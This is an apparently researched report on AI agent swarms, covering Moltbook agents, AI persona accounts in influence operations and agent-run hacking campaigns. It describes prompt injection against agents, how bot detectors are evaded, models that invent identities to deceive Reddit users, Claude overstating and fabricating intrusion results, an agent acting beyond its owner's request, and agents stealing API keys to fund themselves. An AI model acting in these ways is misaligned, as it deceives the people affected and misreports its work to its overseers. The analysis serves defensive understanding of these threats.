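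Other evidence of human involvement is stronger than the timing. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook. TechRadar cites reporting by CNBC that posts appeared to follow explicit human direction each time. These findings are good reason to disbelieve the most famous examples, but they don't show that people directed the hundreds of thousands of ordinary posts that nobody shared. The heartbeat is a simple explanation for how agents could have produced many of those alone.

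### Many posts and little conversation

Agents that post without prompting may still ignore one another, which would make them a fleet rather than a swarm. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) distinguishes two things that interaction on Moltbook can change. One is what agents write, which the study examines for wording and meaning. The other is the network of replies and attention, or who responds to whom.

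Interactions on Moltbook are shallow and mostly one-way. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) followed 27,269 agents, which wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. Only 4.1% of interactions were reciprocal. Almost nine in ten comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and no chain of replies went more than four levels deep. The group of agents that wrote most about consciousness and identity interacted with 38% fewer other agents than the group that wrote second most about these subjects.

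Li's figure for reciprocity is lower still. He drew a link from one agent to another whenever the first commented on a post by the second, and found that 1.09% of 68,207 links ran both ways, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the measure doesn't count an agent's replies to comments on its own posts, but few agents can have written such replies, since comments rarely received any. About 86% of first contacts came from an agent commenting on a new post with fewer than ten votes, which suggests that agents mostly responded to whatever was at the top of the page when they became active.

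The clearest coordination on Moltbook came from people running several accounts. Zhang and colleagues place 3,734 agents, or 13.7%, in puppet clusters, which are groups of accounts controlled by a single operator. They looked for duplicated text, families of similar names, and pairs of accounts that were both active in more than half of the periods when either was. One family had 141 accounts with nearly the same name. These signs can produce false matches, since two strangers may copy the same template or choose the same obvious name. Li, who used only names and a looser rule, put 31% of agents in such groups.

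Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all the comments he collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. A script working through a list of posts would produce this pattern, so by the definitions used here, the four accounts are much closer to a botnet than to a swarm.

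### Norms without relationships

Other studies describe agents behaving much more like a society. According to the abstract of *Agents in the Wild*, agents developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms on others. De Marzo and colleagues found that activity and popularity were distributed much as they are in human communities, with a few agents and posts getting most of the attention. These findings seem hard to reconcile with agents almost never answering each other.

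The studies conflict mostly because they counted different things. Zhang and colleagues measured governance and religion by counting mentions, finding 99,952 of governance and 19,988 of religion. The same study found cryptocurrency keywords in 55.5% of posts, many of which were advertising. These counts show that agents wrote about the subjects a great deal, but not that any agent obeyed a rule, as government requires, or traded, as an economy requires.

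The similarity to human communities is also weaker evidence than it seems. Posts with many votes tend to get more exposure and therefore more votes, which can make popularity very unequal even among users who have no relationships. De Marzo and colleagues also found that, unlike in human communities, the number of votes rose less than proportionally with the size of a discussion.

The norms in *MoltNet* are more substantial because they concern how agents behaved, but they are still compatible with low reciprocity. Agents that read the same submolt could pick up its norms without talking to one another. They would be coordinating through a shared place, as ants do with the trails mentioned at the beginning.

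The one real disagreement left is whether the agents changed one another at all. Agents in a programming community might write alike because they learned from each other's posts, or because they run on a few similar models and write about the same subject. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the same agents before and after they joined, or showing some of them altered posts. Likewise, an agent that scolds another for breaking a norm has enforced the norm only if the other agent then behaves differently.

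Li tried to measure human influence within threads by comparing word counts. In threads started by human-influenced accounts, opening posts averaged 119 words and second-level replies averaged 16. In threads started by autonomous accounts, the averages were 67 and 38. He concludes that human influence fades quickly as agents answer each other. But word count is a crude measure of influence, since even a two-word reply can agree completely with the post above it. Replies are also usually shorter than posts on any site, and only 267 threads went deep enough to be included.

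The studies therefore suggest that agents on Moltbook picked up themes and manners from a shared page, and probably did some of this without prompting. None of them shows a group of unrelated agents choosing a goal, dividing the work and finishing it.

### Agents that read what strangers write

An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook reads text from thousands of strangers and may also have access to its owner's email. Its model receives the owner's instructions and the strangers' posts as parts of the same text, with no certain way to tell which to follow. Security researchers call attempts to exploit this weakness "prompt injection." A security firm got more than 1,000 agents to respond to posts it had placed on Moltbook, so strangers can steer agents that read public text at least some of the time.

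In *Agents in the Wild*, social engineering (persuading or deceiving the target) made up 31.9% of attempted attacks, and prompt injection made up 3.7%. Adversarial posts attracted six times as much engagement as normal ones. Agents also gave away information without much encouragement. Zhang and colleagues counted 25,376 possible leaks, including 6,128 fragments of agents' private instructions and 572 strings that looked like access keys. A single agent was responsible for 8,118 of the leaks, so the total is a poor measure of how careless a typical agent was.

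This weakness could make an autonomous swarm easier to assemble, but it would also make the swarm hard to keep together. Someone who could steer many agents through a public page could assemble a swarm without running or paying for any of them, because their owners already do both. The firm's experiment falls far short of that, since responding to a post takes one step and a campaign would take thousands. If the swarm's agents took instructions from public pages, a rival, a security researcher or a prankster could also give them new ones.

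### Moltbook and the six tests

OpenClaw's files give an agent the lasting identity and memory that the first test requires, but most of Moltbook's early agents did not stay active. Li classed 629 accounts as autonomous in his first observation period, and 474 of them posted nothing in the next. Many were probably experiments that their owners abandoned.

Coordination is the weakest point, since almost all the joint action that researchers could identify came from operators with several accounts. *MoltNet* found that agents respond to rewards by writing more of what earns approval. This is a partial success on adaptation, because the agents had no shared goal to adapt towards.

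The heartbeat lets an agent take part with little human involvement, but nobody knows how many agents took part that way. What an agent can do depends more on the permissions its owner gives it than on Moltbook. Jack Luo, a computer science student, connected his OpenClaw agent to Moltbook and similar sites to explore what it could do. He later discovered that, without being explicitly asked, it had made him a profile on an experimental dating site for agents and was screening possible matches.

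No agent on Moltbook comes close to supporting itself. Owners supply the computers and pay for the models, and Meta can close the site at any time. When Moltbook reset the login keys during the shutdown, an agent could get back in only after its owner noticed the problem and reconnected it.

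## AI-run persona accounts on human social networks

Visitors to Moltbook know the posts are supposed to come from AI agents, but most users of X, Facebook and Reddit expect to be talking to other people. Persona accounts exploit that expectation by posing as people who don't exist. Researchers have found language models writing for such accounts since 2023, but people or fixed software still did much of the work in the cases described here.

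### Why a false majority could persuade people

Schroeder and colleagues, whose definition of a malicious swarm supplies five of the six tests, worry more about what they call synthetic consensus than about any single persuasive post. An operator gives many accounts different personalities and has them express the same view in different words, in communities that have little contact with each other. To readers, the accounts look like strangers who reached the same conclusion separately. People tend to adjust their opinions to those of their peers, often more than to the evidence, so some readers move towards the view. Some also repeat it, which adds real people to the apparent consensus.

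Agreement is informative only if people reach it independently. Suppose 101 people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a single operator writes all 101 answers, the majority is right only as often as the operator, who may not be trying to be right. A reader who can't tell these situations apart will give the operator's opinion far more weight than it deserves. Older botnets that repeated one slogan misled readers less in this way because readers could see that the posts were copies.

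Synthetic consensus depends on secrecy because openly labelled chatbots can't pass for a majority of the public, however many there are. A labelled chatbot can still persuade people by argument.

Schroeder and colleagues separate documented cases from their predictions, and none of the documented cases is a swarm. They list fabricated news outlets, deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns of Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory studies in which language models changed people's deep-seated beliefs. They also cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. They say the harms from swarms would depend on how platforms rank posts, moderate them and make money, and that some trends could limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying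 more on verified news outlets. In an earlier version of the article, they expected people to keep steering swarms in the near term and the agents to adapt only to a limited extent.

Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI can remove the cost and slowness of human labour that held earlier influence operations back. Their main historical example is the large operation that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016 with human staff. In that operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The argument is plausible, but cheaper writing doesn't by itself bring a fake account more readers, and most of the later operations also struggled to find an audience.

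### fox8, a botnet that used ChatGPT

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appear to have used ChatGPT. When ChatGPT refused a request, it often replied with a standard message identifying itself as an AI language model, and the operator had carelessly let some accounts post these refusals as tweets. Yang and Menczer searched for the standard wording and found tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 accounts, about three-quarters were probably people quoting ChatGPT. Some of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news, so Yang and Menczer then collected every account that linked to any of the three.

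ChatGPT seems to have written original posts and replies, including replies to other bots. Fixed software seems to have handled the rest. The accounts followed one another so evenly that each had about 14 followers within the botnet, whereas follower counts among real people vary widely. They also had a similar mix of original posts, replies and reposts. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single probabilistic program chose what each account did and how often. The operator apparently aimed to promote cryptocurrency and the three websites, which reused articles from real news outlets and urged visitors to install suspicious software.

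Menczer later wrote in Salon that the bots had tricked the platform's recommendation algorithm and gained significant numbers of followers. But the original data suggest a small audience. The average account had 74 followers, about 14 of them from within the botnet, and the study did not measure how many people saw the posts. By the definitions used here, fox8 was a scripted botnet that used a language model to write its posts.

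### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind, or finds their view significantly challenged, can award the commenter a "delta", so the forum already had a measure of persuasion.

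*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a later analysis of the comments, reports that language models drafted 16 replies to each post and another model picked the best one. The experimenters compared three approaches. One produced generic replies. Another tailored the reply to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the person's earlier posts. The third used a model they had trained on past comments that had earned deltas. The experimenters also reviewed the comments before posting them (Willison, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*), so a person still approved each action.

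The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* says the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. Outsiders can't properly check that comparison because the draft paper is no longer public and the university has said it won't publish the results. The people awarding deltas had also asked to hear opposing arguments, so they were probably easier to persuade than most social media users.

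Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, spread over 1,515 discussions. The accounts therefore almost never appeared together, and nobody reading a discussion would have seen several of them agree. The accounts were what this report calls a fleet, and the experiment tested whether one disguised agent could win an argument. It did not test synthetic consensus.

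The models also often invented identities in the archived comments. Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label the comments, and people checked samples of the labels. In 43% of comments, the account claimed an identity such as a profession or nationality, and 65% appealed to personal experience, which a model doesn't have. The invented people included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

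The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after the study had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April 2025. Members objected that they had not consented to the experiment or to the profiling, that the forum prohibited undisclosed automation, and that the accounts had impersonated trauma survivors. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project an "improper and highly unethical experiment", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

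The researchers' main safeguard was to review each comment, which they said was meant to keep out harmful or unethical content. This doesn't answer the objections, because a kind and accurate comment from an invented trauma counsellor still deceives its reader, and reviewing the text doesn't obtain the reader's consent. Public disclosures also indicate that the researchers had instructed the models not to prioritise ethical considerations.

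### Influence operations that use AI

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they find in their customers' requests. The case closest to a swarm is in an April 2025 report from Anthropic. A commercial operation that sold political influence to several clients used Claude to run more than 100 persona accounts on X and Facebook. Claude wrote text for the accounts and decided whether each one should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post. The operators took the clients' orders and supplied the personas' political aims. Anthropic said the accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but that none of their content had gone viral.

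Other reports describe models in smaller roles. In January 2025, Google reported that influence groups were using its Gemini model for research, translation and drafting. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* describes an October 2026 OpenAI report on a campaign linked to Iran. The campaign had published about 100 articles under the names of invented writers since July 2025, or fewer than two a week, which one human writer could manage. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that US adversaries also use ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns. Such help could make a campaign more effective, but people would still have to approve the plan and carry it out.

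These reports cover only part of the field, because each company sees only the requests sent to its own models and chooses which cases to publish. It has no such record of operators who run open-weight models on private hardware.

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, describe a more ambitious system. Researchers at Vanderbilt University, who drew attention to them in August 2025, said the documents showed software that collects social media data, builds profiles of individuals and produces messages tailored to them. GoLaxy denied running a bot network. The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wants to build or sell, but much weaker evidence that the system works as described or that many people have seen its output.

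### The US midterm elections of November 2026

None of the findings described here about the midterms on 3 November 2026 shows language-model agents running a network of persona accounts with little human direction. Researchers did find fake accounts and AI-made videos. The midterms were an obvious target for a swarm, and officials had warned about AI-assisted interference for months.

One of the most widely seen operations relied heavily on people. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes two false videos about a Democratic Senate candidate. Researchers attributed them to Storm-1516, a Russian group that often films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. AI probably altered the footage in these videos too. An account created the month before posted them on 20 October, and 15 accounts that a researcher flagged as bots immediately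 shared the post. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and much of the later spread came through influencers who already had audiences. One of the two videos reached roughly 857,000 views within a day.

That campaign also had less need for many invented personas because it could rely on real influencers' credibility. Campaigns can also gain credibility when chatbots repeat their claims. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

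Cyabra, a company that monitors social media, published the largest count of fake accounts. It studied about 168,000 accounts that discussed six campaigns in five states between 31 August and 19 October, and classified about 19,300 as fake or coordinated. According to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections*, which summarizes a *New York Times* report on the study, about one in nine posts showed signs of inauthentic activity. Real users received 99.8% of the views on X. If one in nine posts on X was also inauthentic, the average inauthentic post got roughly one-sixtieth as many views as a real one. Cyabra did not establish who ran the networks. One of its vice presidents said real people operated some of the profiles, so the 19,300 can't be treated as a count of AI agents.

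Other foreign campaigns also had trouble finding an audience. CNA reports that three groups of China-linked accounts got most of their attention on X from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian state-backed operation, targeted US, Israeli and French elections in early October. It used more than 50 fake accounts and 150,000 posts, with more than 1,000 automated accounts to boost them. Those numbers fit a conventional botnet as well as a swarm, since a simple script can repost a message thousands of times.

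US intelligence agencies found that foreign efforts to sway voters appeared minimal overall, but researchers may still find operations, including a swarm, that nobody noticed before the vote. The share of views on X is more informative than the failure to find a swarm, because it suggests the accounts researchers did find reached few people there. However, it doesn't measure the effect of accounts that Cyabra mistook for real users.

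### Experiments on infiltration, coordination and persuasion

A persona swarm would have to get into communities, coordinate its accounts and change people's minds. Researchers have tested each of these abilities separately, mostly in simulations or with paid participants.

In Salon, Menczer describes a simulation in which his group tested tactics that inauthentic accounts could use against an online community. Infiltration, which means getting community members to follow the accounts, was by far the most effective. This makes sense because followers see an account's posts directly. But researchers building a simulation have to assume how willing people are to follow a stranger, which is what a real operator would most need to know. fox8's low follower counts suggest that the simpler bots of 2023 were not very good at infiltration.

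*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested coordination on a simulated platform with 50 agents. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users modelled on real Twitter accounts. In the first version, the ten campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and suggested tactics, which an orchestrator combined into a shared plan. No person guided them during the runs.

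Telling the campaign agents which accounts were their teammates had almost as much effect as giving them a way to plan together. The share of their reposts that went to teammates rose from 82% to 96% once they knew who their teammates were, and was 94% with shared planning. Ordinary users reposted each campaign post an average of 0.75 times when the agents didn't know their teammates, 1.02 times when they did, and 1.19 times with shared planning. Ordinary users commented at about the same rate in all three setups, and the campaign's audience did not become more diverse. An operator may therefore not need an elaborate command system, since agents with a common goal can support one another once they know which accounts to support.

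Orlando and colleagues' simulated campaign faced much easier conditions than it would on a real platform. One account in five belonged to the campaign, half the ordinary users already leaned towards its message, and the audience members were all language models. Each version was run only three times. *IO Factory* (2026), which presents a simulator for comparing influence campaigns under different conditions, cites earlier research on both the promise and the limits of simulated populations.

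The campaign agents also began to sound alike. Their posts averaged about 0.9 in similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning, compared with roughly 0.6 for ordinary users. Synthetic consensus requires accounts that agree but appear to have reached their views separately. The study shows that agents can coordinate, but not that they can look independent while doing so.

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Most of the research team came from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals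 of a major international competition moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Across groups, the number of checkable claims per conversation correlated closely with persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, so an operator with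 no regard for truth might lose little persuasive power.

This is hard to apply to a network of persona accounts. Long, instant replies would look odd on X, and without them a single agent may be no more persuasive than a skilled person. More of the advantage might remain on r/ChangeMyView, where the Zurich comments had a median of 226 words. A swarm could also hold thousands of conversations at once, which no team of debaters could do, but it would need thousands of people willing to talk. Participants in the experiments were paid, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

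The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found no remaining effect of either AI or the canvassers after about four and a half months. Persona accounts that stayed in a community might maintain an effect through repeated contact, but these experiments tested single conversations between strangers. They also did not test the central claim about synthetic consensus, that several AI accounts that agree with one another are more persuasive than one.

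### How the known cases measure up

The commercial operation that Anthropic reported comes closest to a swarm in coordination and reach. Its accounts served common political goals on two platforms, and a model chose their actions in response to other users' posts. This is a limited form of adaptation, short of learning which messages succeed and changing the campaign accordingly. The fox8 accounts appear to have coordinated through preset rules, and the Zurich accounts hardly coordinated at all.

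An account can last much longer than its agent's memory. Most fox8 accounts were over seven years old, but nothing in the study suggests that the bots had any memory of earlier conversations, so there is no evidence that they would have passed the first test. Files like those that OpenClaw agents keep could provide that memory.

Human involvement also varied widely. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment, while fox8's operator apparently checked so little that the model's refusals went out as tweets. fox8's lighter supervision was not a sign of greater capability. Every operation needed someone to provide the accounts and pay for the model, so none was self-supporting.

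### Finding persona accounts

Most older bot detectors assess one account at a time. Botometer, a tool from Menczer's group, uses more than 1,000 features of an account's profile, posts and connections to score it from 0 to 5. It missed nearly all the fox8 accounts. Its training data came from before ChatGPT, and the accounts looked ordinary individually.

Tools that look for AI-written text had different problems. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave near-zero probabilities of AI authorship even to tweets in which the bots had identified themselves as language models. A detector from OpenAI did better. Its scores, averaged over each account's tweets, separated fox8 accounts from human ones fairly well in a test set that was half bots and half people. But when Yang and Menczer ran it on 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts, it labelled 815 as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts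 by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short posts caused many of the errors. For example, "thank you" and "amen" both got fairly high scores.

Detectors also produce many false alarms when bots are rare. Suppose 1 in 100 accounts is a bot, and a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 10% of people. Among 10,000 accounts, it flags 90 bots and 990 people, so a platform that banned every flagged account would ban 11 people for each bot.

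Researchers therefore look for groups of accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. They compare when accounts post, which links and hashtags they use, what they repost and whom they interact with. In fox8, about 0.2% of possible pairs of accounts had a reply from one to the other, compared with 0.016% in a group of other accounts that had posted the same telltale phrase about AI language models. A rate 12 times higher across more than a thousand accounts is hard to explain by chance. The same general approach exposed the puppet clusters on Moltbook.

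This method exploits the fact that any operator's agents have to promote the same goal, even if they vary their wording and personalities. Menczer argues that shared objectives often leave patterns in timing, connections and the way a story develops. The agents in Orlando and colleagues' simulation left clear patterns of this kind. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt by imitating real grassroots movements, so they see detection as a way to make swarms more expensive and easier to discover, rather than to stop them all.

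A candidate's real supporters also share the same links, repeat the same arguments and post heavily during debates. Cyabra's signs of coordination include repeated talking points and bursts of activity around debates, so its count could include some enthusiastic volunteers. Coordination also doesn't show whether a person or a language model wrote the posts. Researchers need other evidence for that, such as the refusals that fox8 accounts posted by accident or an AI company's records.

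Comparing accounts requires data on a large part of the network, and researchers have lost much of their access to it. Yang and Menczer used Twitter's search tools to find fox8 and warned in the same paper that the end of free access might make it impossible to repeat the analysis or find new botnets. Menczer says the US government has since dismantled programmes against influence campaigns and cut research funding. In *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry before the midterms. Private messaging apps are even harder to monitor.

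The known cases are therefore a biased sample. fox8 came to light because its operator failed to filter out refusals, and the Zurich researchers disclosed their own experiment. Menczer calls fox8 the tip of the iceberg and says evidence suggests swarm tactics are already in use. He may be right, since a careful operator would be much harder to find. But people outside the platforms have so little data that they could miss a swarm and can't confirm that one exists. The platforms have much fuller records and could investigate more thoroughly, but outside researchers depend on them to share what they find.

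## Hacking campaigns run largely by agents

Agents that break into computer systems get much clearer feedback than agents that try to change people's minds. An agent can see within seconds whether a login attempt worked, much as the agents that ported Bun could see whether a test had passed. Since September 2025, several companies have documented campaigns in which agents did most of the hacking. People made more of the decisions in some campaigns than in others, and each company saw only part of what happened.

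### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

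The operators gave Claude a false purpose for the work and used it as both the orchestrator and the sub-agents. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then stepped in mainly to decide whether to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen login details to go further into a network, and which data to take and keep.

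In one of the report's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. People contributed about 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples. Their small share was still important, because an attack went no further without approval. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the attacks ran with little more than the click of a button, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. His description fits the hours between approvals better than the whole campaign.

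The operators also had to check the agents' results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have little to check the report against, because it names no victims and gives no technical traces that other security companies could look for in their own records. Anthropic estimated Claude's share of the work from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to the model, so it could not directly see anything the operators did elsewhere. Anthropic also argues that the pace, which reached several operations per second, proves that the model was working autonomously. The pace does show that nobody was typing each request, but an ordinary script can send requests just as fast, so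 it is weaker evidence of how many decisions Claude made.

Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, which the report recommends, so it could gain from exaggerating the threat. But a company doing that would have little reason to report that most of the targets were not breached and that its model made up results. The basic account is therefore credible, but the 80% to 90% figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

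### The Cairn campaign

A year later, another operator apparently managed without the approvals. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* reports the findings of Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge. From about 2 October 2026, he found hackers using roughly two dozen installations of Cairn, free software for having several agents work on one problem. The hackers had left its control panels open to the internet, so Fagerland could watch the agents work.

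The busiest hacker's instructions, written in Chinese, set out some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 characters, about the length of a short English paragraph. Starting on 25 September, the agents attacked e-commerce sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. In about three weeks, they tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded with those of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins.

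*Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* gives slightly different totals from those in Reuters. It attributes to this hacker 1,139 of the 1,269 attacks that NorForge tracked, and puts the success rate at about 10%. A successful intrusion typically took around 23 hours, and one attack ran for more than five days. If the failed attempts lasted about as long as the successful ones, around 50 attacks would have been under way at any given time, far more than one person could follow closely.

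Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 per successful intrusion. That is about $4 for each site the agents tried, so the hacker could afford to fail nine times out of ten. The estimate is rough. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website*, a Vietnamese report, NorForge had no usage data, and the figure leaves out the hacker's other costs.

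Some of the agents' work impressed Fagerland, who has spent nearly three decades in security. When the agents found no weakness in one large company's main application, they looked for other systems connected to the company, chose one and worked on it for hours before reporting success. He had assumed that such agents would need some supervision, and now thinks they don't.

The evidence for this campaign is better than the evidence for GTG-1002 because Reuters, which did not discover the campaign, reviewed the hacker's Cairn activity, identified victims and contacted them. SharkNinja confirmed that the hack had reached a separate site with product support information, and two smaller businesses acknowledged intrusions. Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. Cummins was still investigating.

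Most of the other companies did not reply, and Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. The agents also wrote most of Cairn's records. If they overstated their results, as GTG-1002's agents did, the true number of intrusions could be lower than 100.

Reuters also cites an earlier case. In September, the Israeli company Gambit Security documented an agent-driven campaign that breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

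### ARTEX and ConnectWise

ARTEX is another free program that runs a group of agents. Its author published it in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. On 21 October, Microsoft reported that a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegation, according to Singh (2026) in *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*.

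The campaign had two parts with very different results. In the first, the group tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. It failed more than 151,000 times and apparently never succeeded, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). In the second, it used credentials stolen from ConnectWise, a company that sells IT management software, to try to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations. ConnectWise's customers had already given its applications access to their Microsoft 365 systems, so the group didn't need the customers' passwords.

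Most of these attempts failed too, but Microsoft says the group gained lasting, high-level access at many organisations, in several cases less than three hours after first targeting them. Microsoft did not say how many. Huntress, a security company, counted almost 1,000 organisations with sign-in activity from the attackers' address and more than 300 with a successful sign-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean the attackers took data.

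It is harder to say how much of this depended on agents. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that the group used ARTEX to compromise ConnectWise itself. But in the passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), Microsoft mentions ARTEX only when describing what the group did after gaining access. Nobody has publicly explained how the group stole the credentials that made the rest possible.

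The sign-ins that followed also look like conventional automation. Huntress found that they went through the organisations in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested "a script working from a target list". Agents were probably more useful inside the customers' systems, where accounts and permissions were arranged differently at each organisation. The figure of 2,250 therefore reflects how many organisations the stolen credentials could reach more than how capable the agents were.

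### A campaign that stole its own computing power

Amazon obtained unusually direct evidence of what another set of operators told their agents. It runs decoy servers that imitate popular services for using language models. Agents running on ARTEX sent these servers requests containing records of their own campaigns. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes what Amazon learned. The largest campaign began on 3 October and ran until Amazon disrupted it on 5 November.

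The agents searched for API keys, which let software use a paid AI service and charge the owner's account. They tested the keys, added the working ones to a shared pool, and used that pool to run the language models for their next searches. Of the cases described so far, this campaign comes closest to supporting itself. Its operators could avoid paying for the language models, its largest running cost, as long as the agents found keys faster than the owners cancelled them.

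The operators still gave the agents fairly detailed instructions. They set a fixed order of countries, told the agents to put businesses ahead of personal projects, and ruled out government sites and targets in mainland China. They also told the agents how to grade each stolen key. Amazon warns that the attackers did not necessarily breach every target in the records.

| Campaign | What people decided | What agents did | Main evidence |
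|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Targets, plus approval at three main points | 80% to 90% of the tactical work | Anthropic's records of requests to Claude |
| Cairn | Type of target and preferred tactics | Whole intrusions, typically lasting 23 hours | Open control panels, which NorForge and Reuters both examined |
| Storm-0940 | Scope and goals | Scanning and password guessing; their share of the later work is unclear | Sign-in records from Microsoft and Huntress |
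| Theft of API keys | Order of countries, priorities and exclusions | Finding, testing and pooling keys | The agents' own records, captured by Amazon |

### Whether the agents formed a swarm

The press called the Cairn agents a swarm, for example in *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). By the definitions used here, the word fits an attack on a single target much better than it fits the campaign as a whole.

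The software lets agents coordinate closely within a single attack. In Cairn, one of the leaderless designs described at the beginning, agents have no fixed roles and don't message each other. Each agent reads a shared board of confirmed findings and planned next steps, chooses a task and writes up the result.

A central planning agent directs ARTEX's worker agents, according to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* (2026), a Japanese account of Microsoft's analysis. The planner reads a shared record of findings and issues short instructions. The workers carry them out and add what they learn to the record, and each addition prompts the planner to choose the next step. GTG-1002 also had an orchestrator.

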